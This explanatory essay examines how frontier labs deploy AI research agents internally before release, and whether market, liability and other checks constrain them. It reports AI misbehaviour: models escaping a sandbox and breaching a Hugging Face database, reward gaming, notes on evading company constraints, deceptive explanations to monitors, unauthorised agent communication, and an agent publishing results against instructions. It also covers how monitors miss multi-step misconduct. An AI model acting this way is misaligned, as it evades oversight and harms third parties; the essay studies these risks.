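# AI research agents inside the laboratories that build them: which checks apply before a model reaches customers

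## What internal deployment of research agents is, and how far it has gone

Internal deployment means making an AI system available for operational use only within the organisation that developed it, while external deployment means making it available to customers, partners or the public. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, usually deploy a new model internally first, so for some weeks or months only their own staff can use it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have published the most about what happens during that period.

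A research agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step research or engineering work, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results, with limited human direction. It opens files, runs programs, reads the output and picks its next step, whereas a chatbot answers and waits. An agent sometimes works for hours before anybody looks at the result. Much of the work agents do inside the laboratories is research on the next models.

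A bounded agent works within limits on its task, permissions, running time or resources that somebody set in advance, and it stops when the task is done. For example, an engineer might tell an agent to fix a failing test (a test is a short program that checks whether another program gives the right output). The agent reads the error message, finds the fault, edits the code and runs the test again, stopping when the test passes. An open-ended agent has no set point at which to stop. It might be told to keep lowering a model's training loss, which measures how far the model's predictions fall from the data it is learning from. The agent changes the training recipe, trains a small model, keeps the change if the loss is lower than before, and starts again. The task alone doesn't determine how much freedom an agent has, though. A manager who gives the loss-lowering agent a hundred hours of computer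 time and no network access has restored many of the limits that the instruction left out.

When a developer sells an agent to outsiders, several checks apply. Customers can refuse to buy it, or cancel if it deletes the wrong files. Large companies and government departments can use their procurement rules to demand security reviews and limits on access before they sign. People the agent harms can sue for damages. Insurers can charge more to cover a risky agent, or decline to cover it. Limits that come from buyers' power to refuse, leave or set contract terms are market checks, and those that come from the developer's expectation of paying for harm to others are liability checks.

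A developer that uses an AI agent in its own laboratory sells nothing and signs no customer contract, and some writers conclude that this is the least constrained setting for deploying AI. Others reply that statutes and self-interest still restrain the developer, or that agents deployed outside the laboratory are less constrained than the list of checks suggests. The hacking incidents that AI agents caused in 2026 intensified the dispute. How much the dispute matters depends partly on how much research the agents do and how early they start.

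### From the end of training to the announcement

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in the spring of 2026, shows the usual order of events. After training ends, the developer tests the model for dangerous and useful abilities and opens it to staff, who can use it as a research agent from that day. While staff use the model, the developer tests it further and writes a system card, the document that reports what its tests found. The developer then announces the model, and later gives outside users access. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for at least six weeks when the company announced it.

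The technology news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff in March 2026, before the announcement, and that the median respondent estimated producing roughly four times as much with the model. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so the poll is better evidence that researchers relied on the model than of how much faster they worked.

The evidence of what the model could do is firmer. In a June 2026 essay on using AI to build AI, Anthropic describes a benchmark in which an AI system gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything and confirm the results. AI systems managed this about 20% of the time in 2024 and were scoring near the benchmark's maximum fifteen months later. The essay also cites METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures the length of the tasks a model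 can complete, in hours of skilled human work. METR's estimate for Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what its tasks could measure.

Rerunning a paper is more engineering than research. There is less evidence on the harder question of whether a model can tell which experiment is worth running. Anthropic compared the next step that a model proposed in real research sessions with the one the human had chosen. According to gentic.news, the best model's proposal was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, when the best model was Mythos Preview. Anthropic still judged people to be better at choosing problems and recognizing dead ends.

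### What the companies report

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from almost nothing in February. According to Scripps News, the company counts Claude as leading a piece of work when it can take a task from a high-level prompt to a finished result, with a human mainly reviewing and approving rather than guiding each step. Claude has some part in 90% of the research and development. About 30,000 agents work on research and engineering inside the company at any given time, and 6% to 12% of computing resources, depending on the task, go to safety monitoring. Anthropic released the 26% figure alongside three measurements meant to convey the pace of AI development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

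When an agent "leads" a task, a person still writes the prompt and approves the result, so the task can be an ordinary, bounded one. The count of 30,000 includes both agents fixing a test and agents that have spent days reducing a loss. Anthropic's headline figures don't give the split between them, which matters for the dispute over constraint. If the company's figures are accurate, they do show how fast the change was, from near zero to a quarter in about half a year.

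In the same month, OpenAI also said that, by its internal measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", meaning a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. A later OpenAI update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that between March and October such agents' success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

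The intern claim needs its qualifier because, given those rates, an agent that fails on most day-long tasks when left alone can do several days' work only if somebody keeps stepping in. The rates also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

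OpenAI's researchers use AI agents heavily. At the list prices that outside customers pay, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62% more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The company aims to build an AI researcher, a step beyond an AI intern, by March 2028.

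### METR's study of Anthropic

All of these figures come from the companies themselves. METR then published an outside measurement on 5 November 2026, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies do give it access to models and free usage, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

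METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Much of METR's own account appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same). The researchers had benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute (the processing power used in training), headcounts, spending on agents, staff surveys, internal documents on what agents had contributed unaided, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic declined a small number of data requests, and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the internal systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

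The public part of METR's case rests on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. The rate of progress is the slope of that number across models over time. METR estimated that the slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times the slope before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence it could not publish, is that progress on well-specified tasks is around twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be very surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

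Unreleased models contribute a good deal to this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. METR still listed Model 2 as unreleased more than three months after it finished training, at least twice the interval known for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's system card for a public model, Haiku 5.5, had given an acceleration of 1.7 times; METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer, unreleased models. thezvi concedes that, from the public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Outsiders who follow only released models therefore see the acceleration late and only in part.

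METR estimates that about 80% of the speed-up is due to Anthropic's use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. On the simplest reading of that share, a laboratory running at twice its old pace would fall back to about 1.2 times if it lost its agents. METR attributes much of the initial acceleration, in late 2025, to other causes. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, sets out the reasoning that remains public: a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not have kept it going this long, and it began at about the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. This reasoning is only suggestive, and most of the argument for 80% is in passages that Anthropic removed.

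Staff also told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. This fits with the 26% that Claude "leads", since a human is still involved at the start and end of those tasks. It is harder to reconcile with staff's estimates of their own productivity. In informal polls in October, users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into them, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for experiments to run and for colleagues to make decisions.

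The estimate has drawn objections. Lorica reports that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it drops to 1.4 times when the comparison includes other laboratories' models. METR suggests that the drop may have occurred because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but for a different reason. He argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, that large runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability, and that the trend is less steep after accounting for that jump.

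Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered that the benchmark line was never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that wasn't redacted. He may well be right, but readers can't check this. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried a partial check with public data, expecting to cast doubt on the result, but ended up convinced by it. No reanalysis can change the fact that the index only covers tasks with answers that are easy to grade, and messier work may have sped up less, or more.

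The study's main weakness is its redactions. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything non-public, took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material, which they do. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the decision in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is a serious safety concern, though withholding the details on those grounds also protects Anthropic's commercial interests. A reader can reasonably conclude that Anthropic's research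 has sped up and that AI is a substantial cause, while treating both the doubling and the 80% as the judgement of informed people whose best evidence is not public.

### Anthropic's later position

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold close to what METR measured. The company meets it when it observes or expects two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that the leading indicators pointed to less than a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that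 METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report, although most of the researchers concerned, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic changed its answer. It said in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the system card covers a single released model, while the filing covers the direction of the whole laboratory. But the filing does not name a future model or say how large the expected acceleration is or when it will come. McCandlish had promised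 a report with the company's own analysis "in the coming weeks". On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

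## The case that internal research is the least constrained setting

The basic argument for concern about internal deployment appeared in January 2025, in METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. At the time, developers' safety policies and much of METR's own work centred on testing a model before its public release. Makers of cars, toys and medical devices also test before release, and METR thought this suited them because the buyer is usually the person most at risk from a faulty product. A powerful AI system can harm people who never bought it, even before it goes on sale.

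METR had three kinds of harm in mind. Someone could steal the model and misuse it. Employees could secretly misuse it. Or an agent could pursue goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to computers outside the company. Testing a model just before release does little about theft, and it comes too late to prevent anything that staff or agents did while the model was in internal use. METR still wanted companies to run those tests, since they prevent a lot of harm by customers, but it objected to companies treating an unreleased model as completely safe.

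Of these, theft is the weakest reason to single out internal use. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, think an internally deployed model would be no easier for an outsider to steal than a public one, and possibly harder. But an internal model can be more valuable to a thief. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, argue that internal systems may be well ahead of public ones in areas such as hacking and biotechnology, which makes them attractive to foreign governments.

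A later incident supports the general point about harm to outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from an isolated test environment while running without their usual guardrails. They broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares this to a new airplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers. Developers now hardly dispute the point. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios in November that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (2026).

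However, METR's post claims only that internal research can be dangerous, not that it is the least constrained setting for AI.

### Apollo's two scenarios

In April 2025 Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a longer treatment, *AI Behind Closed Doors*. It describes two ways the internal use of more advanced systems could end badly.

In one scenario, a company gives a misaligned system (one with goals its developers didn't intend) an open-ended task, such as improving AI research and development, and loses control of it. Almost any extra resource or access would help with so broad a task, so a system that pursued it single-mindedly would have reason to acquire more computing power and wider permissions, and to hide any behaviour that might lead staff to switch it off. It would also be writing the code and data that shape its successors. Delaney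 and colleagues suggest it could interfere with those successors by, for example, poisoning the training data, tampering with the next model's tests, or corrupting the AI systems that grade the next model's answers. Such changes could build up from one model to the next, and staff might struggle to find them.

Some early evidence suggests that this scenario is no longer purely hypothetical. Transformer cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could get free of the company's constraints. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR concluded, as its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it, that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that run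 on their own without people knowing. "Plausibly" and "minimal" heavily qualify that finding, and a few hidden agents are a long way from a captured research programme.

In the other scenario, the systems may do exactly what their owners want, and the danger comes from the owners. A company whose agents do its research can expand by buying chips instead of hiring people. If those agents then speed up work on better agents, the company could pull far ahead of its rivals, and perhaps of governments, without anyone outside noticing. A handful of people would then have enormous power and very little to check it. Human researchers might object, resign or talk to a journalist, so replacing them with agents removes a constraint on the company. The scenario rests on argument alone, since nobody has measured anything like it.

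The two scenarios call for different remedies. If a company monitors its agents more closely, it is more likely to catch a misaligned one, but monitoring agents doesn't restrain the company's leaders. Restraining them requires someone outside the company to know what it is doing, so Apollo recommends disclosure to governments as well as technical controls.

### Internal and external deployment compared

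*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) gives the most systematic comparison of the two settings. It focuses on what American and European law leaves out, but the comparison is useful even to readers who aren't interested in the law.

Kwon and Casper begin with how developers configure the system. A model on sale has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the developer adds content filters and rules on use. Inside, companies often work with helpful-only models, which have had no such training and comply with any request. The internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental code and launch training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the developer's servers. They acknowledge a rationale for the looser configuration, which is that the company controls the environment and the users are its employees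 rather than anonymous strangers.

Employees can also have more direct access to a model than customers, who use it through an interface that limits, meters and records what they do. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite the model's standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and could cause harm with it, either deliberately or by writing a bad prompt. Internal agents can also call on other agents, with little human supervision of the group as a whole. Such groups may behave in ways that testing each agent separately would not reveal.

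Internal applications also have higher stakes. Kwon and Casper mention analyzing detailed user data and planning business strategy, but AI research is the application that matters most to their argument. They describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment. A company's choices about its research agents affect which products exist later and how soon, so even someone who cares only about the safety of released models has a reason to care about internal ones.

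Internal models are also harder for outsiders to observe. When a model is on sale, users complain about it, researchers test it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it, so a regulator can learn a good deal without asking the developer. With an internal model, outsiders learn only what the company decides to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where American regulators keep inspectors on site, and with medicines, where companies submit detailed trial plans before testing begins.

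An internal system is also harder to inspect because it may not remain a single, stable model. Customers want a version that stays the same because they build their own products on it. Laboratory staff don't need that stability. They can keep training a model on the company's code, connect it to other systems, and split it into variants that develop separately, so an inspector who examined one model in January might find several rather different ones in March.

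The usual definition, from Kwon and Casper, excludes any model that is also on sale. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) think this is too narrow. They want to count any model that does privileged work inside a laboratory, such as producing training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can also use it. They have a point. An agent with write access to the training code has that access whether or not an identical model is on sale, and the limits buyers negotiate in their own contracts don't restrict what the developer's copy may access.

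### Where "least" comes from

None of these works sets out the full argument in one place. Assembled from all of them, it goes roughly like this:

- Outside buyers penalise unpredictable agents, and a developer's own laboratory has no outside buyers.
- Research rewards better results without any natural ceiling, so there is always a reason to let an agent continue.
- Internal versions have fewer safeguards and wider permissions.
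- Outsiders can't see what the agents do.
- A developer that moves slowly loses ground to its rivals.

Therefore, the argument concludes, internal research is the least constrained setting in which anybody deploys AI.

The sources use the word "least" only for the point about visibility. Kwon and Casper write that the systems hardest to control operate in the contexts "least accessible to standard oversight mechanisms", and a footnote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* applies the same word to transparency. The other points compare a developer's own use of a model with its sales to customers, so they can show at most that internal use is *less* constrained. Kwon and Casper compare just these two settings. Showing that internal research is the least constrained setting would also require comparing it with every other setting, including private use by people who download a model.

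Internal research could also be the least visible setting without being the least constrained. If a laboratory discloses nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it imposes strict rules on its agents or none. The argument therefore needs the further premise that restraints don't hold when no outsider can check them. That is a reasonable suspicion about companies in a race, but it is probably the premise on which the two sides differ most.

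The visibility premise also has exceptions. For its risk report, METR had access to the most capable internal models at four developers and to non-public information about how the companies used them. Charnock and colleagues mention a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. But this access was by invitation, and companies can stop inviting inspectors, so outsiders see only what developers let them see. Toh (2026) concludes in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards have to cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

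The premise about buyers is plausible, but the three founding works do little to establish it. Stix and colleagues argue that companies have weaker incentives to apply safeguards inside than outside, and they concede that this is speculative. METR's comparison with cars can also be used against the premise, because buyers refuse a dangerous product mainly to protect themselves. If an agent's victims are strangers, its buyers may not care very much, and external deployment would then lack part of this check too. Evidence about contracts is needed to show how much safety buyers demand.

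A lot of work besides AI research has no ceiling. An investment firm, for example, can give a purchased agent the open-ended task of improving its trading strategy. Inside a frontier developer, though, the improved result may be a better agent, which then does the next round of work. The lack of a ceiling therefore explains why a developer would want long runs and why their consequences might compound, but it doesn't show that nothing restrains them.

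The claim about safeguards covers both the model's own training to refuse, which helpful-only versions lack, and the controls the company puts around the model, such as monitoring and network restrictions. A model can now have one without the other. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, research fellows who have written with senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, said in October that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed", as Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'*. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it now monitors all internal deployments that use tools and believes frontier models should train with no live internet access. If this is accurate, a model in training has less freedom on the network than many agents that customers run on their own computers. OpenAI is describing its own conduct, and it made these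 changes after the Hugging Face break-in, so its account doesn't contradict what Chan and Manning said about earlier practice. It does mean that "fewer safeguards" applies to particular companies at particular times and could stop being true.

The last premise of the case is that competition discourages strong protection of internal models. Such protection can require isolated computers, tight access controls and checks on staff, all of which cost money and slow people down. Kwon and Casper argue that the first company to get transformative internal systems gains a compounding advantage, so it has a strong incentive to skip some of these measures. Delaney and colleagues add that developers may hold back models that are especially good at AI research, for fear of helping competitors. Those models would then stay longest where outsiders see least. But competition also pushes companies to rush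 products to customers, so it supports the case only if a lead in research is worth more than a lead in sales. The compounding argument makes that likely but doesn't prove it.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how these premises interact. Suppose a developer can stop an agent in the evening or let it run overnight unwatched. The overnight run would add $30,000 of value and raise the probability of a serious incident by 0.9 percentage points. If *L* is the loss the developer itself expects to bear from one incident, the added risk costs it 0.009 × *L*. The overnight run pays only if that cost is less than $30,000, so *L* must be below about $3.33 million.

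Suppose also that an incident does $10 million of damage to third parties wherever the agent is working. If customers are using the agent, the developer expects to pay half of that, lose $3 million because customers leave, and suffer $1 million in damage to its own business. If the agent is working inside the laboratory, the developer expects to lose no customers and to pay only a tenth of the third-party damage, perhaps because victims would have trouble proving where the harm came from.

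| | With customers | In the laboratory | In the laboratory, with a higher own loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own loss | $1m | $1m | $3m |
| Lost customers | $3m | none | none |
| Payment for third-party damage | $5m | $1m | $1m |
| Total loss per incident (*L*) | $9m | $2m | $4m |
| Expected cost of the longer run | $81,000 | $18,000 | $36,000 |
| Is it worth it for $30,000? | No | Yes | No |

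The middle column shows the case that worries METR, Apollo and the rest. The developer is acting rationally when it lets the agent run, but it considers only $9,000 of the $90,000 expected loss that the longer run imposes on third parties.

In the last column the developer is still in its laboratory with no customers, but it refuses the run. The only change is that its own loss has risen from $1 million to $3 million, as it might if an incident could ruin an expensive training run or halt work for several weeks. Wider liability would have the same effect. If the developer's own loss stays at $1 million, it will refuse once it expects to pay more than about 23% of the third-party damage. Losing customers does not change the decision outside the laboratory, because the total without that loss is $6 million and the developer still refuses. On these numbers, the decision depends on how much the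 developer itself loses in an incident and how much of the third-party damage it has to pay for.

Changing the other premises also affects the result. If competition makes the same night's work worth $40,000, the cut-off rises to about $4.44 million, and the developer in the last column allows the run after all. If the agent has already finished a bounded task, the extra hours are worth nothing and don't justify any risk. If weaker safeguards double the added risk to 1.8 percentage points, the cut-off falls to about $1.67 million, and the developer in the middle column, with $2 million at stake, should now refuse. A developer that removes safeguards therefore has more reason to restrict its agents, provided it knows how much risk it has added.

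## The case that internal research is constrained by other means, or that other settings are freer

In the worked example, a developer without customers still refused the overnight run once its own potential loss was large enough. Critics of the "least constrained" claim can use that result to argue that other restraints may take the place of customers. These include the developer's exposure to loss, its control over the machines, the market's later response, and the people who work for the company or own it. Critics can also point to settings outside the laboratory that seem to have even fewer checks. Few of these arguments have been made in full by a single author, so parts of what follows are reconstructed from what companies and commentators have said on related points.

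### What the developer itself can lose

One argument, reconstructed here, is that a developer has reason to be careful with its research agents even if no customer demands it, because the developer would bear the losses itself. A research agent works next to its developer's most valuable property, including model weights, training code and unpublished results. A customer's agent can delete the customer's files, but it normally can't corrupt the developer's next training run. The developer therefore has more of its own property at risk inside the laboratory than outside it, and the wide permissions that worry Kwon and Casper put still more at risk.

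Anthropic does spend money to avoid such losses. The goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* include preventing theft and sabotage of its models and dangerous use "within Anthropic itself". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards, and later temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to strengthen security.

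An agent can also publish research that its lab meant to keep internal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that found a better way to train small language models as part of a public contest. OpenAI had told it to report the result only on the company's internal chat, but it posted the method publicly. OpenAI took the post down quickly, but six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model.

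But a loss restrains the developer only if the developer notices it, or at least expects it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that automated development could do damage by mechanisms that are "hard to notice and costly to revert". According to Transformer, a model could, for example, fudge a few numbers, bury inconvenient results, or nudge researchers towards dead ends. Nobody knows the right answer to a research question in advance, so a sabotaged experiment may look like an ordinary failed one. Anthropic discarded those three days of training because its staff saw what was happening. If they had missed it, the loss would have been larger but would not have restrained anyone at the time.

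The developer's loss can also be much smaller than everyone else's. If a foreign government steals a model, the developer loses part of its commercial lead, while the public is exposed to whatever that government does with the model. According to *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, AI companies are far from being able to keep out a determined state, and reaching that level of security would slow their research a lot. A developer that weighs slower research against only its own loss will protect its models less than the public would want. Anthropic's security drive did take priority over research where necessary, which shows that developers have a real incentive to take precautions. That incentive is strongest for visible losses that fall on the company, and weakest for hidden sabotage and harm to outsiders.

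### Known users and logged machines

Inside the laboratory, the developer knows every user by name, owns the machines, and can record each command and withdraw access whenever it likes, whereas customers are strangers who run the agent on their own computers. Kwon and Casper accept this premise, as the previous section noted. OpenAI comes closest to making the full argument. Because use of its misbehaving model was "limited and monitored", the company could find the problems, pause access, turn the failures into new tests and then let staff back in. Pausing a product already on sale would also interrupt the work of every business that relied on it.

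The contrast between internal use and customer use is a bit overstated. Kwon and Casper describe outside access as metered and logged too, so a developer that runs a model on its own servers can see customers' requests and the model's answers. It usually can't see what customers' computers then do with those answers. The advantage inside the laboratory is mostly that the developer can see the whole task and interrupt it.

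But a company that can keep logs doesn't necessarily read them. *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* divides monitoring into logging (recording what the model does), analysis (looking for trouble in the record) and enforcement (acting on it). It advises readers to assume that a company lacks full visibility into its internal AI use unless the company specifically says otherwise.

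Later disclosures support some of that suspicion. Anthropic acknowledges that it watched some high-risk test runs live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, using automated tools. In a September letter to Anthropic's chief executive, the Texas congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that an intrusion in April had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. He asked whether anybody had collected the network logs and whose job it was to read them. The intrusions are imperfect evidence about research agents because they happened during tests on an outside firm's systems. Another lapse involved contractors, whom Anthropic could easily have monitored. Its filters against biological-weapons help did not run on 133 million of their chats over eleven months, according to The Next Web's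 *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Even a company that reviews every log can miss misbehaviour. People can't read the output of 30,000 agents, so other AI systems do most of the reading. Daily Sabah, summarising a report by Axios, writes that the most advanced internal models have given deceptive explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. OpenAI found that many of its controls checked one action at a time, but a series of acceptable steps could lead to a result nobody would have approved. It built a monitor that checks the whole sequence and tested it by replaying a small set of earlier episodes. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity.

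Both companies have extended their monitoring since the incidents. OpenAI's changes include better log collection and a system that checks the model's output one token (a short piece of text) at a time, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Anthropic now reviews most internal agent use after the fact and can block some dangerous actions before they run. These changes made the argument from control stronger in late 2026 than a year earlier, though it would be stronger still if the companies had made them before the incidents.

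### Bad agents and bad products

Another argument is that market pressure still constrains internal research, but with a delay. If research agents fake results or cut corners, they will produce worse models, customers will notice, and the developer will have to run its research properly or lose sales. An early version of the main premise appears in *Inside Google DeepMind's effort to understand its own creations* (2024), where Albergotti, the technology editor of Semafor, argued that the work that makes AI safe also makes it reliable, and that unreliability was the main thing holding the technology back. He was writing about models on sale, so applying his point to research agents is a reconstruction.

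An experiment by Anthropic gives this argument some support. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) where models had cheated or reviewers had found cheating easy. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its isolated environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less. If cheating on tasks and attacking other people's systems have a common cause, then a developer that prevents cheating to please its customers also makes its models somewhat safer. However, the experiment tested one model trained on flawed environments, and only in simulations, and Anthropic itself doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment.

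The most obvious reply is that lost sales come too late. If an agent breaks into a company this summer, a drop in the developer's sales next spring won't help that company. Some models may also never reach the market. Anthropic's Model 2 was more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), and The Next Web reported in August that the company had no plans to release it. Customers can respond only to the products such a model helps to build. If one of those has a flaw, they will have trouble tracing it to a research agent, and the developer may too.

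More seriously, an agent can be both dangerous and very good at research. OpenAI observes that the persistence that makes long-running models useful also gives them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. An agent that gets around a network restriction to finish an experiment may well produce a better model, and that model will sell. So the market should eventually discourage sloppy or dishonest research, but it gives the developer much less reason to discourage reckless behavior that improves the model.

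### Staff, directors and shareholders

A laboratory's employees, directors and shareholders can also object to what it does. Employees see an agent's odd behaviour before anyone else does, and they can complain, resign or talk to a reporter. Directors can demand explanations and replace executives, and shareholders can sell their shares. This argument is again a reconstruction, but there are signs of each kind of pressure.

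An OpenAI employee who posts as roon welcomed the decision to take down a "well loved system" for more testing, even though it slowed internal work, in a post reprinted in TheZvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*. More than two dozen people told Axios about safety concerns at Anthropic and OpenAI in November, and some of them wanted training to stop. For investors, Anthropic's share prospectus lists "existential risks to humanity" among the risks to the business, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. In the same article, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, says that a laboratory whose models caused damage would face "incredible" civil and criminal liabilities. Huang regards the fears as a distraction and meant this partly as reassurance, but the prospect of such liabilities would still worry a director.

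It is less clear how much these people can do. Some of the employees who spoke to Axios feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety, which suggests they didn't think speaking up internally was enough. Information can also fail to reach senior managers. Casar notes that a team at OpenAI saw its agents communicating without authorisation in late May, well before the Hugging Face break-in, but the company acknowledged that nobody had told senior managers how significant this was.

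Employees, who are supposed to be a check, may also be right about the danger but unable to act on it at one company. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* quotes an open letter signed by 1,400 employees of frontier laboratories, who wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. The number of employees could also shrink as agents take over more of the research, which Apollo's scenario of concentrated power assumes.

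Shareholders worried about a low share price might ask for faster research just as easily as for safer research. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price for the first time, in premarket trading, on the day the Axios story appeared, according to International Business Times UK, but nothing shows that the story caused the fall. A prospectus warning informs investors about what they are buying but doesn't stop the company from carrying on.

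### Dean Ball's remedy

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, shares much of the concern about internal use but doesn't accept that it calls for strict rules. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* summarises his view that companies will increasingly make their most consequential decisions before any public release, when rules triggered by a release don't apply. When OpenAI disclosed the problems with its unreleased model in July, Ball rejected both alarm and complacency. He wrote that the solution lay in "careful measurement and monitoring, an engineering mentality, and transparency".

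Ball had set out a fuller version in February, before he joined the company, in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. He thought trusting the laboratories was the best option, because he doubted that officials could design good safety standards for a technology changing this fast. But he didn't want to trust them blindly. He compared the present situation to a law that makes companies publish their accounts in a world without auditors. He suggested that private bodies, with federal oversight, should check whether laboratories follow their own safety policies. An insurer could require such a check before covering a laboratory's liabilities.

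Ball acknowledged that the industry could capture the verifiers, the checks could turn into box-ticking, and the cost could keep new companies out. He also disclosed a small stake in an AI insurance startup, which is relevant to the part about insurers.

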